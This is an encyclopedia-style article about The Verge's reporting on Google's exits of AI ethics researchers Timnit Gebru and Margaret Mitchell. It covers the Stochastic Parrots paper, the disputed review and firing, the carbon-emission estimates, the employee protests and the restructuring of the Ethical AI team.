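# The Verge's coverage of Google's firings of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

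## The researchers, the paper and what The Verge published

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of artificial intelligence. Google ended Gebru's employment in December 2020, which she called a firing and the company called a resignation, and it fired Mitchell in February 2021. Both women had helped write a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn to predict and produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Google had asked Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it. The Verge, an American technology news site, covered the affair from December 2020 to Google's developer conference in May 2021. It did some of its own reporting and took a good deal from Bloomberg, Axios and Reuters.

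### The people and the team

Gebru trained at Stanford's AI laboratory and became known for a 2018 study of facial recognition. The software it tested misidentified dark-skinned women about 35 percent of the time and made almost no mistakes on white men, according to Data Center Dynamics. MIT Technology Review's *I started crying* reports that she also developed methods for documenting and auditing AI models, and that in 2016 she co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field. She joined Google in 2018, according to The Verge's *Google's ethical AI researchers complained of harassment long before Timnit Gebru's firing*. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that people at the company had objected to her becoming a manager, and that her boss, Samy Bengio, had to ask her on their behalf whether she knew that a manager represents Google and that Google can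 fire her.

Mitchell had worked on bias in machine learning and on language models for images. Capacity Media credits her with establishing the team, while ZDNet's *Google fires top ethical AI expert Margaret Mitchell* says Google hired her to lead it alongside Gebru. Capacity Media's version fits the dates better, since Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* says the team was created in 2017, before Gebru joined. The two then ran it together for about two years.

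Google had recruited the team's members from underrepresented communities and several fields, and it held the team up as proof that it took the ethics of its technology seriously. In *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, Hao (2020) called it one of the most diverse teams in AI. The team studied Google's own products as well as the wider field. In one project, Gebru wanted to learn whether pedestrians' skin tone affected how well self-driving cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, detected them.

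The team belonged to Google Brain, the AI laboratory inside Google Research. Bengio managed it and reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research. Jeff Dean ranked above them and headed Google Research and all of Google's AI work. Dean had co-founded Google Brain and later became Google's chief scientist. *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, reported that he is leaving to form a startup.

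### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the people building language models had given too little thought to the risks. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, shares first authorship with Gebru. The last name on the title page is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell.

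"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The published text is later than the draft Google reviewed in October 2020, as it cites web pages that the authors looked up in January 2021. It is therefore a good guide to their argument but not to the exact text Google's reviewers read.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings, meaning that it estimates how likely each candidate is to fill a gap, given the words before the gap or on both sides of it. These models were growing fast. BERT, which Google created in 2018, had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, a Google model from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes, about 4,600 times the parameters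 and 47 times the text.

Bender and colleagues took their main figures on carbon emissions and computing costs from earlier work by Emma Strubell and others, who estimated that training one translation model released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The 284 tonnes include an automated search through many possible designs, so an ordinary training run would emit less. A single run of the basic BERT model needed roughly the energy of a flight across the United States. Strubell's group also estimated that a gain of 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues made the moral argument that the people harmed by climate change were often not the ones who would benefit from the models. The Maldives, for example, may be under water by 2100, and nobody was building comparable models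 for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

An enormous dataset can still come from a narrow group of people. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web, favoring pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. Cleaning the data can make it less representative. The makers of one large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. Because the list included "twink," the filter also removed pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

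Developers who collect more text than they can document end up with an undocumented dataset that is too large to document afterward, a problem Bender and colleagues call "documentation debt". They recommend that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers.

Bender and colleagues found that about 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. The time researchers spent raising BERT's test scores left less for methods that capture meaning and for small, well-chosen datasets for more of the world's languages. Bender and colleagues also doubted what the scores measured. Other researchers had altered the test questions to remove accidental clues, and Bender and colleagues argued that this work showed the models had been exploiting those clues without understanding the language.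 They also argued from linguistics that a language pairs forms with meanings, so a model trained on data containing only forms has no access to meaning. Test scores could not settle that conclusion, which depends on a theory of what meaning is.

People look for an intention behind any text that reads smoothly, because that is how they understand each other. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has none. They called it a "stochastic parrot", "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. To illustrate the harm, they cited the arrest of a Palestinian man by Israeli police after machine translation turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The arrest happened in 2017, before BERT existed, so it shows the danger of trusting fluent output, not a danger specific to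 large models. They conjectured that size could add to this danger because larger models write longer coherent passages, which could hide the oddities that warn a reader of a bad translation. They had direct evidence that size increased a different risk, since researchers who tried to extract personal information from models' training data got more of it from larger models.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers weigh costs before they build, consult the people a system will affect, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works back to the causes. It did not call for a ban. The researchers also addressed the objection that language models had improved speech recognition, and with it automatic captions for deaf people. They replied that there might be other ways to improve captions, and that if large models proved essential,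 developers should look for ways to limit their misuse, perhaps by watermarking their output.

The concerns about energy use, poorly documented data and fluent but false text persist in late 2026. The doubt about whether this line of research was leading anywhere has held up least well, because language models now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

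Google had a commercial stake in the subject. The Verge's *Timnit Gebru's team at Google is going public with their side* (2020) pointed out that the company was already using BERT in search, and Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* said language models were used in almost every English query. Bender and colleagues warned that a biased model used to expand search queries could influence the results. Google's stated objections were to the paper's quality and its late submission. Its plans for the technology became clearer in May 2021, when chief executive Sundar Pichai made language models the center of the company's I/O conference, which The Verge covered in *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O*.

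### What The Verge found and what it relayed

The Verge launched in 2011, and Vox Media published it during these months. Zoe Schiffer wrote its first report, which Google News listed under the headline "Google fires prominent AI ethicist Timnit Gebru". Several competitors on the same page were more careful. The headline on Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi's report attributed the claim to the researcher with the words "Says She Was Fired", and Rob Copeland's headline also attributed it to her. The Verge took Gebru's word from the start on the disputed question of whether she was fired, and it kept writing "fired" in the following months.

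Gebru broke that story herself on Twitter late on December 2. Her posts did not include the text of her email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal Google mailing list, and Bloomberg's *Google's Co-Head of Ethical AI Says She Was Fired for Email* (2020) reported that its contents were unknown. Casey Newton, who had left The Verge and founded the newsletter Platformer, published the email there in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The Columbia Journalism Review credits him with publishing it first.

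The Verge often combined first-hand reporting, based on interviews and documents, with findings it credited to other outlets. Relaying a finding adds no evidence for it, so a Bloomberg story still rests on Bloomberg's evidence however many sites repeat it. The Verge's December 7 article contains its own interview with Alex Hanna, a researcher on Gebru's team, alongside material from MIT Technology Review and Wired. The Verge corrected that article because the first version credited the team's letter with 1,500 signatures that belonged to a separate petition. Two days later, The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes for Timnit Gebru controversy* (2020) relayed an email that Axios said it had obtained first, in *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). The same Verge article also drew on an internal analysis of Google's paper approvals that The Verge had reviewed.

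In February 2021, The Verge mostly relayed other outlets' reporting. It took the news in *Two Google engineers quit over firing of ethical AI leader Timnit Gebru* from Reuters and added a statement from Google. Bloomberg was the source for *Google is restructuring its AI teams after Timnit Gebru's firing*, and Fortune (2021) also credits Bloomberg with first reporting those changes. Axios was the source for *After firing a top AI ethicist, Google is changing its diversity*, which covered new rules for publishing research and for executive pay. The Verge asked to see the rules, but Google declined and pointed it to the Axios article.

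In April, The Verge relied on Bloomberg's reporting for *Google AI manager resigns following controversial firings of two top researchers*, on Bengio's departure, and for an article on earlier harassment complaints, which also includes a statement from Google. In an analysis that month, Vincent (2021) argued that the firings had damaged Google's reputation badly and perhaps irreversibly. The May article on I/O includes an interview with Bender, but its remarks from Dean come from CNET.

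The Verge's fullest original reporting is a March 2021 feature, *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived*. It describes how Pedro Domingos, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, and Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower, spent two months attacking Gebru's work as advocacy posing as science. Anonymous accounts joined in, and some told her to "go back to Africa". Lissack tweeted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the Gebru controversy, before Twitter suspended him.

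The Verge interviewed Gebru, Domingos and Lissack. Domingos said he was resisting people who want to decide which speech is harmful, and Lissack said he found it offensive that the media presented the paper as good science. The site also checked with Google, which confirmed that two accounts whose owners claimed to work there did not belong to employees, and with George Washington University, which could not verify a visiting professorship on Lissack's résumé. On March 1 Dean wrote publicly that Google had no connection to Lissack and that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who did not want to hear from him.

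Two further reports are about Mitchell. Jon Porter covered the lockout in January, when Google cut off her access to its network. Gebru had made the lockout public on Twitter (Fortune, 2021). Schiffer covered the firing in February, which Mitchell announced on Twitter herself.

| Date | Author | Headline or subject | Who had the news first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 3, 2020 | Schiffer | *Google fires prominent AI ethicist Timnit Gebru* | Gebru, on Twitter |
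| Dec 7, 2020 | Schiffer | *Timnit Gebru's team at Google is going public…* | Gebru's team, in an open letter |
| Dec 9, 2020 | Schiffer | *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes…* | Axios |
| Jan 2021 | Porter | Mitchell's lockout | Gebru, on Twitter |
| Feb 4, 2021 | unconfirmed | *Two Google engineers quit…* | Reuters |
| Feb 18, 2021 | unconfirmed | *Google is restructuring its AI teams…* | Bloomberg |
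| Feb 19, 2021 | Schiffer | Mitchell's firing | Mitchell, on Twitter |
| Feb 19, 2021 | unconfirmed | *After firing a top AI ethicist…* | Axios |
| March 2021 | unconfirmed | *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google…* | The Verge |
| April 6, 2021 | unconfirmed | *Google AI manager resigns…* | Bloomberg |
| April 2021 | Vincent | Analysis of Google's reputation | The Verge (analysis) |
| April 21, 2021 | unconfirmed | *Google's ethical AI researchers complained…* | Bloomberg |
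| May 19, 2021 | unconfirmed | *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O…* | Google, at its conference |

These articles are mostly about how Google treated its researchers, with fairly little about the research. Bender's list of selected press coverage of the paper, on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page, runs to January 2024 and includes nothing from The Verge. Three of the listed articles are by Hayden Field, who wrote them for other publications and later became The Verge's senior AI reporter.

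## Whether Gebru resigned or was fired, and whether her paper was reviewed fairly

### From submission to exit

In September 2020, Gebru messaged Bender to ask whether she had written anything about the ethics of the new language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write the paper together. Seven people worked on the draft, five of them at Google, and senior people at the company knew about it early. When Gebru mentioned it to Dean in October, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a Wired feature with the fullest chronology of the affair.

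Gebru submitted the paper to Google's internal publication review on October 7. The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public* reported that Google approved it shortly after midnight on October 8. The authors then sent it to the conference.

Six weeks later, on November 19, a meeting with Kacholia appeared on Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. Kacholia told her to retract the paper, or take the Google authors' names off it, by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. By Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document proposed no specific edits. It criticized the paper for treating its topics "casually" and being too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own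 uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page answer, which she titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know who had written the criticisms. ("The Aether", the affiliation beside Mitchell's pseudonym on the published paper, may echo that title.) She told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia never engaged with the answer. On Monday, November 30, Kacholia only asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

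On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to make sure her team could cope.

Gebru sent the second email to Brain Women and Allies, where colleagues had been working on a document about how few women the organization had hired that year. She advised them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference", since leaders faced "zero accountability" for missing diversity goals. Without naming Kacholia, she described the order to retract the paper, and she suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside. Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, which she credited with making technology companies report their diversity figures.

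Kacholia replied on December 2 that Google could not agree to the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on vacation in Austin, Texas, and first heard the news when a member of her team messaged her to ask whether she had resigned.

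Early reports confused some of these details. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) named Dean as the sender of the final email, and Gebru's first tweet also said that Dean had fired her. On December 7 The Verge wrote that "the leaders of the ethical AI team" had turned down her conditions, although those leaders were Gebru and Mitchell. Its December 9 article correctly named Kacholia but made the doubtful claim that the email to the list led to the conversation in which Gebru set her conditions. That order suggests she was bargaining for her job after offending her managers. In Simonite's chronology she was bargaining over the paper, and the two emails went out on the same day.

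### Resignation or firing

Google's case is that Gebru herself raised the possibility of leaving. She confirmed this the day after her exit, telling the Los Angeles Times she had warned Kacholia that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion. Dean's email to staff that morning, which Platformer published, said that Gebru had set conditions and had written that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google would not meet them, he wrote, and it accepted and respected "her decision to resign". The immediate end date does not by itself refute this, because an employer can accept a resignation and still not want the person to work out their notice.

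Gebru says she had not yet given notice. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a tweet that ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reproduced. She had asked for conditions first and said that she would respond after her vacation. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" when she got back. She told NPR that Google had "resignated" her, a word her team had adopted. Her supporters called the resignation story false in a petition quoted in ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*. They argued that Google had ended her employment at once and used the email to the list as a pretext.

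Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions for staying and proposed to leave at a later date if Google refused them, and that Google refused and chose the date she left. Their dispute is over whether a conditional offer to leave becomes a resignation when the employer rejects the conditions.

"Fired" seems the better word for what happened on December 2. Gebru had offered to leave on terms that included time for a handover, and Google rejected all her terms. Kacholia also gave a reason based on Gebru's conduct, which she would not have needed just to accept a resignation. In his account to staff, Dean left out that reason and Gebru's offer to take her name off the paper. He mentioned the email to the list only to say he felt bad that hundreds of people had received it and to ask them to keep working on diversity programs.

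Still, Google's claim that Gebru resigned had some basis. Google was unwilling to meet her conditions, so she would probably have left within weeks or months anyway, and the word "fired" alone doesn't convey that. The Verge used both descriptions in one article, which referred to a petition against "Gebru's firing" and reported that Kacholia had "preemptively accepted Gebru's resignation".

### The two-week rule

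Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, though Google requires two weeks for this sort of review, and that they had then obtained approval and submitted it without waiting for reviewers' feedback. He said a group from several parts of the company reviewed it afterward and decided it fell below Google's bar for publication, mainly because it "ignored too much relevant research".

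The Ethical AI team responded on December 7 in a letter on the Google Walkout Medium account, which dated from the 2018 employee walkout. The team wrote that there was "no hard requirement" to give two weeks' notice for a review and that Google had applied its policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". The team's data showed that 41 percent of approvals came after the deadline. The Verge reported that the "vast majority" came right before it, which contradicts the team's figure. Its next article changed this to "most", which is consistent with the figure.

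On December 7 The Verge attributed the figure to data from the team, as Vice did, but on December 9 it cited an "internal analysis" that it had reviewed. These are probably the same analysis, and if so the two articles are one piece of evidence. The Verge's review makes that evidence somewhat better, but neither article gives the number of papers or the period covered.

If the 41 percent is roughly right, Google regularly approved papers after the deadline and did not strictly require approval beforehand, and Gebru's paper, approved within hours of its submission for review, was not unusual. The figure is weaker evidence about Dean's actual complaint, which concerned notice, because it would also include a paper submitted three weeks early that a slow reviewer approved late.

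The figure also cannot show why Google acted against this paper. That would require knowing what happened to the other late papers, how many of them Google ordered its researchers to retract after approving them, and what they were about. So the data gives some support to the word "unevenly" but none to "discriminatorily", which would require comparing how Google treated different authors.

The team had a stronger argument about what happened after the approval. According to VentureBeat (2020), the team wrote in its letter that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper before the formal review, and that Bengio and a subject expert had approved it in September. When Google ordered the retraction, the final version wasn't due for over a month, yet the authors got no written feedback and no chance to revise. Even if they had broken the two-week rule, there was time to fix any problems.

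According to Simonite, Google said it held back the feedback because managers feared Gebru would spread it around the company. Her email to the list gives that fear some support, but she wrote it after Google had refused to hand over the document.

It is also unclear what kind of review this was. On December 23 The Verge (2020) reported that Google's standard review is meant to stop researchers from accidentally revealing trade secrets, and that a separate review for "sensitive topics" goes further. Dean objected to missing literature, which is normally a matter for peer reviewers. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that "this is not peer review". She said that the draft had 128 citations and that the authors had sent it to many of the people they cited, including people who build large language models and people likely to disagree. The conference's own reviewers later accepted the paper.

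### The carbon estimates

Dean complained that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies". His email did not name any of that research, but his charge can be checked against published figures on carbon emissions.

The main figure in the published paper is the estimate of 284 tonnes by Strubell's group. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (April 2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, with Dean as last author, recalculated it as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less.

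The estimate concerned an automated search by Google researchers through about 15,000 candidate designs for a translation model. The researchers used a smaller stand-in model that needed 2.3 times less compute per training step, and trained it on batches one-eighth the size. Strubell's group assumed that every trial used a full-size model. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

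The rest of the gap comes from the equipment. Google's chips did about 3.3 times as much work per watt as the ones Strubell's group had assumed, and its data center in Georgia used 10 percent more energy for overhead such as cooling, compared with 58 percent in an average American one. Patterson and colleagues multiplied 200 chips by 6.8 days and an average draw of 208 watts per chip, added the 10 percent, and got about 7.5 megawatt-hours. At 0.431 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, that is 3.2 tonnes.

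The best-known number in that part of the paper was badly wrong. Bender and colleagues also slightly misdescribed it, writing that Strubell's group had trained the model when it had only estimated the emissions from Google's architecture search. But the correction appeared about five months after Kacholia's order and a month after the paper, so Gebru could not have ignored it. Patterson and colleagues, who include the people who ran the original search, conceded that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered through their earlier paper and hard to piece together. They also thanked Strubell for her suggestions.

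They then did the same calculation for five large language models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Energy (megawatt-hours) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (Google) | 11 | 86 | 47 |
| Meena (Google) | 2.6 | 232 | 96 |
| GShard (Google) | 619 | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | 1,500 | 179 | 59 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 1,287 | 552 |

The emissions are measured in carbon dioxide equivalents, after accounting for the clean energy that Google buys on the local grid. The GPT-3 figure is an estimate that assumes average American electricity.

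These results support both sides. Training GPT-3 released about as much as 110 average people emit in a year, nearly twice the discredited figure of 284 tonnes, so it was reasonable to worry about emissions from the largest models. But Bender and colleagues wrote that environmental impact "scales with model size", and the table shows that the connection is loose. Switch Transformer has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet training it released about a ninth as much. It uses only 0.1 percent of its parameters for each word or word fragment it processes.

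Dean therefore had a point about efficiency. The published paper mentions some of the relevant work, such as compressed versions of BERT, tools for measuring energy use, and advice to run experiments in regions with cleaner electricity. The draft that Google reviewed may have had less of it. Either way, a few sentences and citations would have dealt with the objection. Simonite reports that the decision to block the paper puzzled many AI researchers, because complaints about citations usually lead to a revision. He could not establish who made the decision or why. Some people at Google suspected that the research had come too close to search and advertising, while others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI felt Gebru's group was intruding on their work.

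### The protests and Pichai's memo

The petition for Gebru went up on the Google Walkout account. By midmorning on December 4 it had more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google employees, according to *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020). The Verge counted more than 1,500 employees on December 7 and more than 2,300 on December 9, plus 3,700 people from outside Google. By December 15 more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed. The number of employees barely rose after that, and The Verge reported 2,695 on February 4. The signatories wanted Dean and the others responsible to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team, and they wanted Google to explain it to the public and commit to academic freedom.

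Pichai wrote to all staff on December 9. He said he was sorry that the affair had made some employees "question their place at Google", and said the company had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". He promised a review of the circumstances, which would consider "de-escalation strategies" among other things. He did not apologize to Gebru or say that ending her employment was wrong, and he avoided both "fired" and "resigned". Gebru replied on Twitter that the note was far from an apology.

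A week later, on December 16, the Ethical AI team sent its own demands to Pichai and other executives, Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported for Bloomberg in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru her job back at a higher level, Dean and Kacholia to apologize to her, and managers to be trained in racial literacy. It also wanted a public commitment to academic integrity. It asked that Kacholia be removed from its chain of command because "we have lost trust in her as a leader". The radio station WCLK (2020) reported that this demand arose from the researchers' accusation that Kacholia had gone around Bengio, their direct supervisor, to fire Gebru. Bengio had said he was "stunned".

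Two engineers outside Gebru's team quit over her exit. David Baker, an engineering director who worked on trust and safety, had been at Google for more than 16 years. In a letter dated January 5, he wrote that Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler", and he left on January 19, according to KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit*. Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, announced his departure on Twitter on February 3. He was also protesting the treatment of April Christina Curley, a Black diversity recruiter who said Google had fired her in September 2020 for speaking out about racism. Google told The Verge that it disagreed with Curley's description of her termination but would not comment on her claims.

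## Mitchell's firing and the restructuring of the Ethical AI team

### The locked account

Mitchell ran the Ethical AI team alone after Gebru's exit and openly criticized Google. Shortly before Google began investigating her, she sent the company an email calling Gebru's firing "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision", VentureBeat reported.

On January 19, 2021, Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's work email seemed to have stopped working. Axios' *Google is investigating the actions of another top AI ethicist* reported that Google confirmed it had locked the account. Google said its security systems automatically lock an account when its login details may be compromised or its activity triggers a rule about sensitive data. The day before, according to the company, these systems had flagged an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several accounts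 outside Google. Exfiltrating data means moving it out of a protected network, usually without permission.

An unnamed source told Axios that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

On the day of the lockout, Mitchell also mocked Pichai on Twitter for planning to meet leaders of historically Black colleges and universities instead of repairing the harm Google had done to Black women. That tweet probably did not cause the lockout, since Google dated the detection to January 18, but by then she had been criticizing the company for weeks.

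In *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021), the Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google, which normally refuses to comment on personnel matters, had publicly accused an employee it said it was still investigating. The union was not neutral, since Mitchell and many of her team were members. About 200 workers had formed it earlier that month, according to Fortune.

The Verge's account of the lockout relies largely on Axios, and The Verge dropped some of the attribution over time. On February 18 it reported as fact that Mitchell had used a script. On April 6 it wrote that Google had terminated her "after using a script to search her emails" and left out the allegation about files. A reader of that article would think she had lost her job for searching her own inbox, when Google's complaint was that she had sent material out of the company.

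### The firing and what is in dispute

Google fired Mitchell on February 19. It told her in a message to her personal email address, according to a tweet by Gebru that Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?* reproduced. Most reports, including The Verge's, say her lockout lasted five weeks or more, but January 19 to February 19 is about four and a half weeks.

Google said a review of Mitchell's conduct had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies. These included taking "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", according to the company's statement in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*.

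Mitchell tweeted "I'm fired." A minute earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she had written that Gebru's firing had traumatized her and the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". The following month, she said in CNN's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* that she had "no doubt" that her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru "led to me being banned and then terminated". Her lawyers made the same argument in a press release.

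Neither Google nor Mitchell seems to dispute that she used a script. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, attributes this detail to Mitchell. Simonite's sources inside Google said the script retrieved notes she had kept in her corporate Gmail account about allegedly discriminatory incidents.

The two accounts disagree about the files. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell was sending emails she had exchanged with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other email addresses. This supports Google's claim that material left the company's systems. It also partly reconciles the two descriptions. Emails about discrimination at work are likely to name colleagues and repeat what they said in confidence, so Google could fairly call them private data of other employees. They fit "business-sensitive documents"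 less well, and Google did not say what those documents were.

The other disagreement is about motive. An automatic rule can explain why Mitchell's account locked, but people at Google decided to keep it locked for a month and then to fire her. Sending colleagues' private data to outside accounts would be a serious matter at most companies, whatever the reason. Google may also have been glad to be rid of a critic. Judging between these motives would require knowing how Google treated other employees who set off the same rule, and Google offered no such comparison. On the public evidence, Mitchell probably did break a security policy, but it is unclear whether Google would have fired a less critical employee for it.

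### Croak's center

On February 18, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google moved her team, which had reported to Dean through Bengio and Kacholia. The company announced that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would lead a new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise inside Google Research and report directly to Dean.

*Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that the center took over the Ethical AI team and other employees who worked on fairness in machine learning, computer vision, language processing and products. The center had ten teams in all. *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (Telecompaper, 2021), citing Reuters, adds that Croak's responsibilities included accessibility, social good and fairness in health algorithms.

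The Ethical AI team got part of what it had asked for in December, since Kacholia no longer oversaw it. But it lost Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, and Dean remained in overall charge. Google fired Mitchell within a day, leaving the team without a lead of its own.

Croak had spent much of her career on internet telephony, and at Google had worked on keeping its services reliable. Axios noted that none of her work related directly to ethical AI. Her academic training was closer to the subject. She told Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, that her dissertation had looked at how societal factors influence bias between groups.

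Croak also knew the dispute well. She sat on the internal council that reviews Google's most sensitive technology decisions, and when Gebru told her about the Stochastic Parrots paper in 2020, she said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, according to Simonite. A few days after Gebru's exit, Croak moderated a meeting at which Dean and Kacholia faced researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network. Alex Hanna, the team member The Verge had interviewed in December, told CNN that the team met Croak several times that month and went through its demands point by point. Hanna had felt they were making progress.

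Bloomberg reported the reorganization late on February 17, before Google had told the team. Hanna tweeted the next day that the team was "the last to know" about a change its own advocacy had prompted, and that Google had broken a promise to keep the team informed.

In a video announcing her appointment, Croak said that researchers disagreed about whose definitions of fairness and safety to use, and that she hoped they could discuss it "in a more diplomatic way". VentureBeat noted that neither the video nor the accompanying blog post mentioned Gebru or Mitchell. Croak also did not mention large language models when she discussed what the center might study. Gebru told VentureBeat that she had admired Croak and confided in her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done.

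### The policy changes and the unpublished findings

Hours before Google fired Mitchell, Dean told staff that the investigation of Gebru's exit was over. His memo, which Axios obtained for Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), announced four changes:

- Google would judge vice presidents and more senior executives partly on diversity and inclusion goals.
- It would streamline its process for publishing research.
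- It would hire more staff to work on retaining employees.
- It would introduce new procedures for sensitive employee exits.

Accounts of the first change differ. Axios wrote that the goals would affect executives' pay, and The Verge repeated this, while CNN and Bloomberg wrote that they would count in performance evaluations. Both accounts may be right, because companies often base bonuses on evaluations. CNN also reported that Google would more than double its retention staff and have human resources review sensitive exits.

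The word "streamline" was too vague to show how research would change. A Google source later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. Bloomberg similarly reported that one of Dean's February memos gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research. Adding reviewers could make the process more predictable but was unlikely to simplify it.

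Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry. He did not apologize directly to Gebru, and The Verge's *After firing a top AI ethicist* noted that he did not call her exit a firing.

Google declined to say what the investigation had found. The December petition had called for a transparent, public investigation, but a spokesperson told VentureBeat that Google's legal team had worked on this one with outside counsel. The new procedures for employee exits suggest that Google thought it had handled Gebru's departure badly, but they do not show whether the investigators thought she had resigned or whether they examined the decision to block her paper.

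Google later reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had carried out much of this. Google said it had made its research review more consistent and transparent, appointed human resources specialists for sensitive exits and more than doubled its retention team. But when a reporter asked in 2022 whether it had changed the research review, Google declined to answer, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Hanna told Tech Brew that the process was still "arbitrary" and that a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it.

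Fortune (2025) reported that Google dropped its diversity hiring goals in February 2025 while reviewing its programs in light of court decisions and executive orders affecting federal contractors. Those goals are separate from the 2021 rule for executives, though the rule would presumably mean less without them.

### The complaints from 2018

On April 21, The Verge summarized a Bloomberg investigation into the team's earlier years. Bloomberg had drawn on more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers.

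In the fall of 2018, soon after Gebru joined Google, she and another researcher, Katherine Heller, told their managers that a colleague in Dean's AI group had been accused of sexual harassment at another institution where he also worked. Late that year, Gebru and Mitchell raised the matter with Dean over lunch. They also complained that women got lower positions than less-qualified men and that managers excluded and undermined them. Mitchell said vague complaints to human resources about her personality had kept her from a promotion.

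Dean said he had not heard the harassment claims and would look into them, but he disputed that women were systematically getting lower positions than they deserved. Soon afterward he put the accused man in charge of a significant research project. Dean fired the man in July 2019 for "leadership issues". By then Google had also received allegations about the man's behavior at Google, which it had not finished investigating. When the man threatened to sue, company lawyers suggested that the women who had reported him hire their own counsel.

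Dean did act on some of the women's other concerns. According to Simonite, Google promoted Gebru, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors. But in 2019 the two women and two colleagues circulated a document in which they asserted that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags" and that senior managers dismissed remarks about inequality as "temper tantrums".

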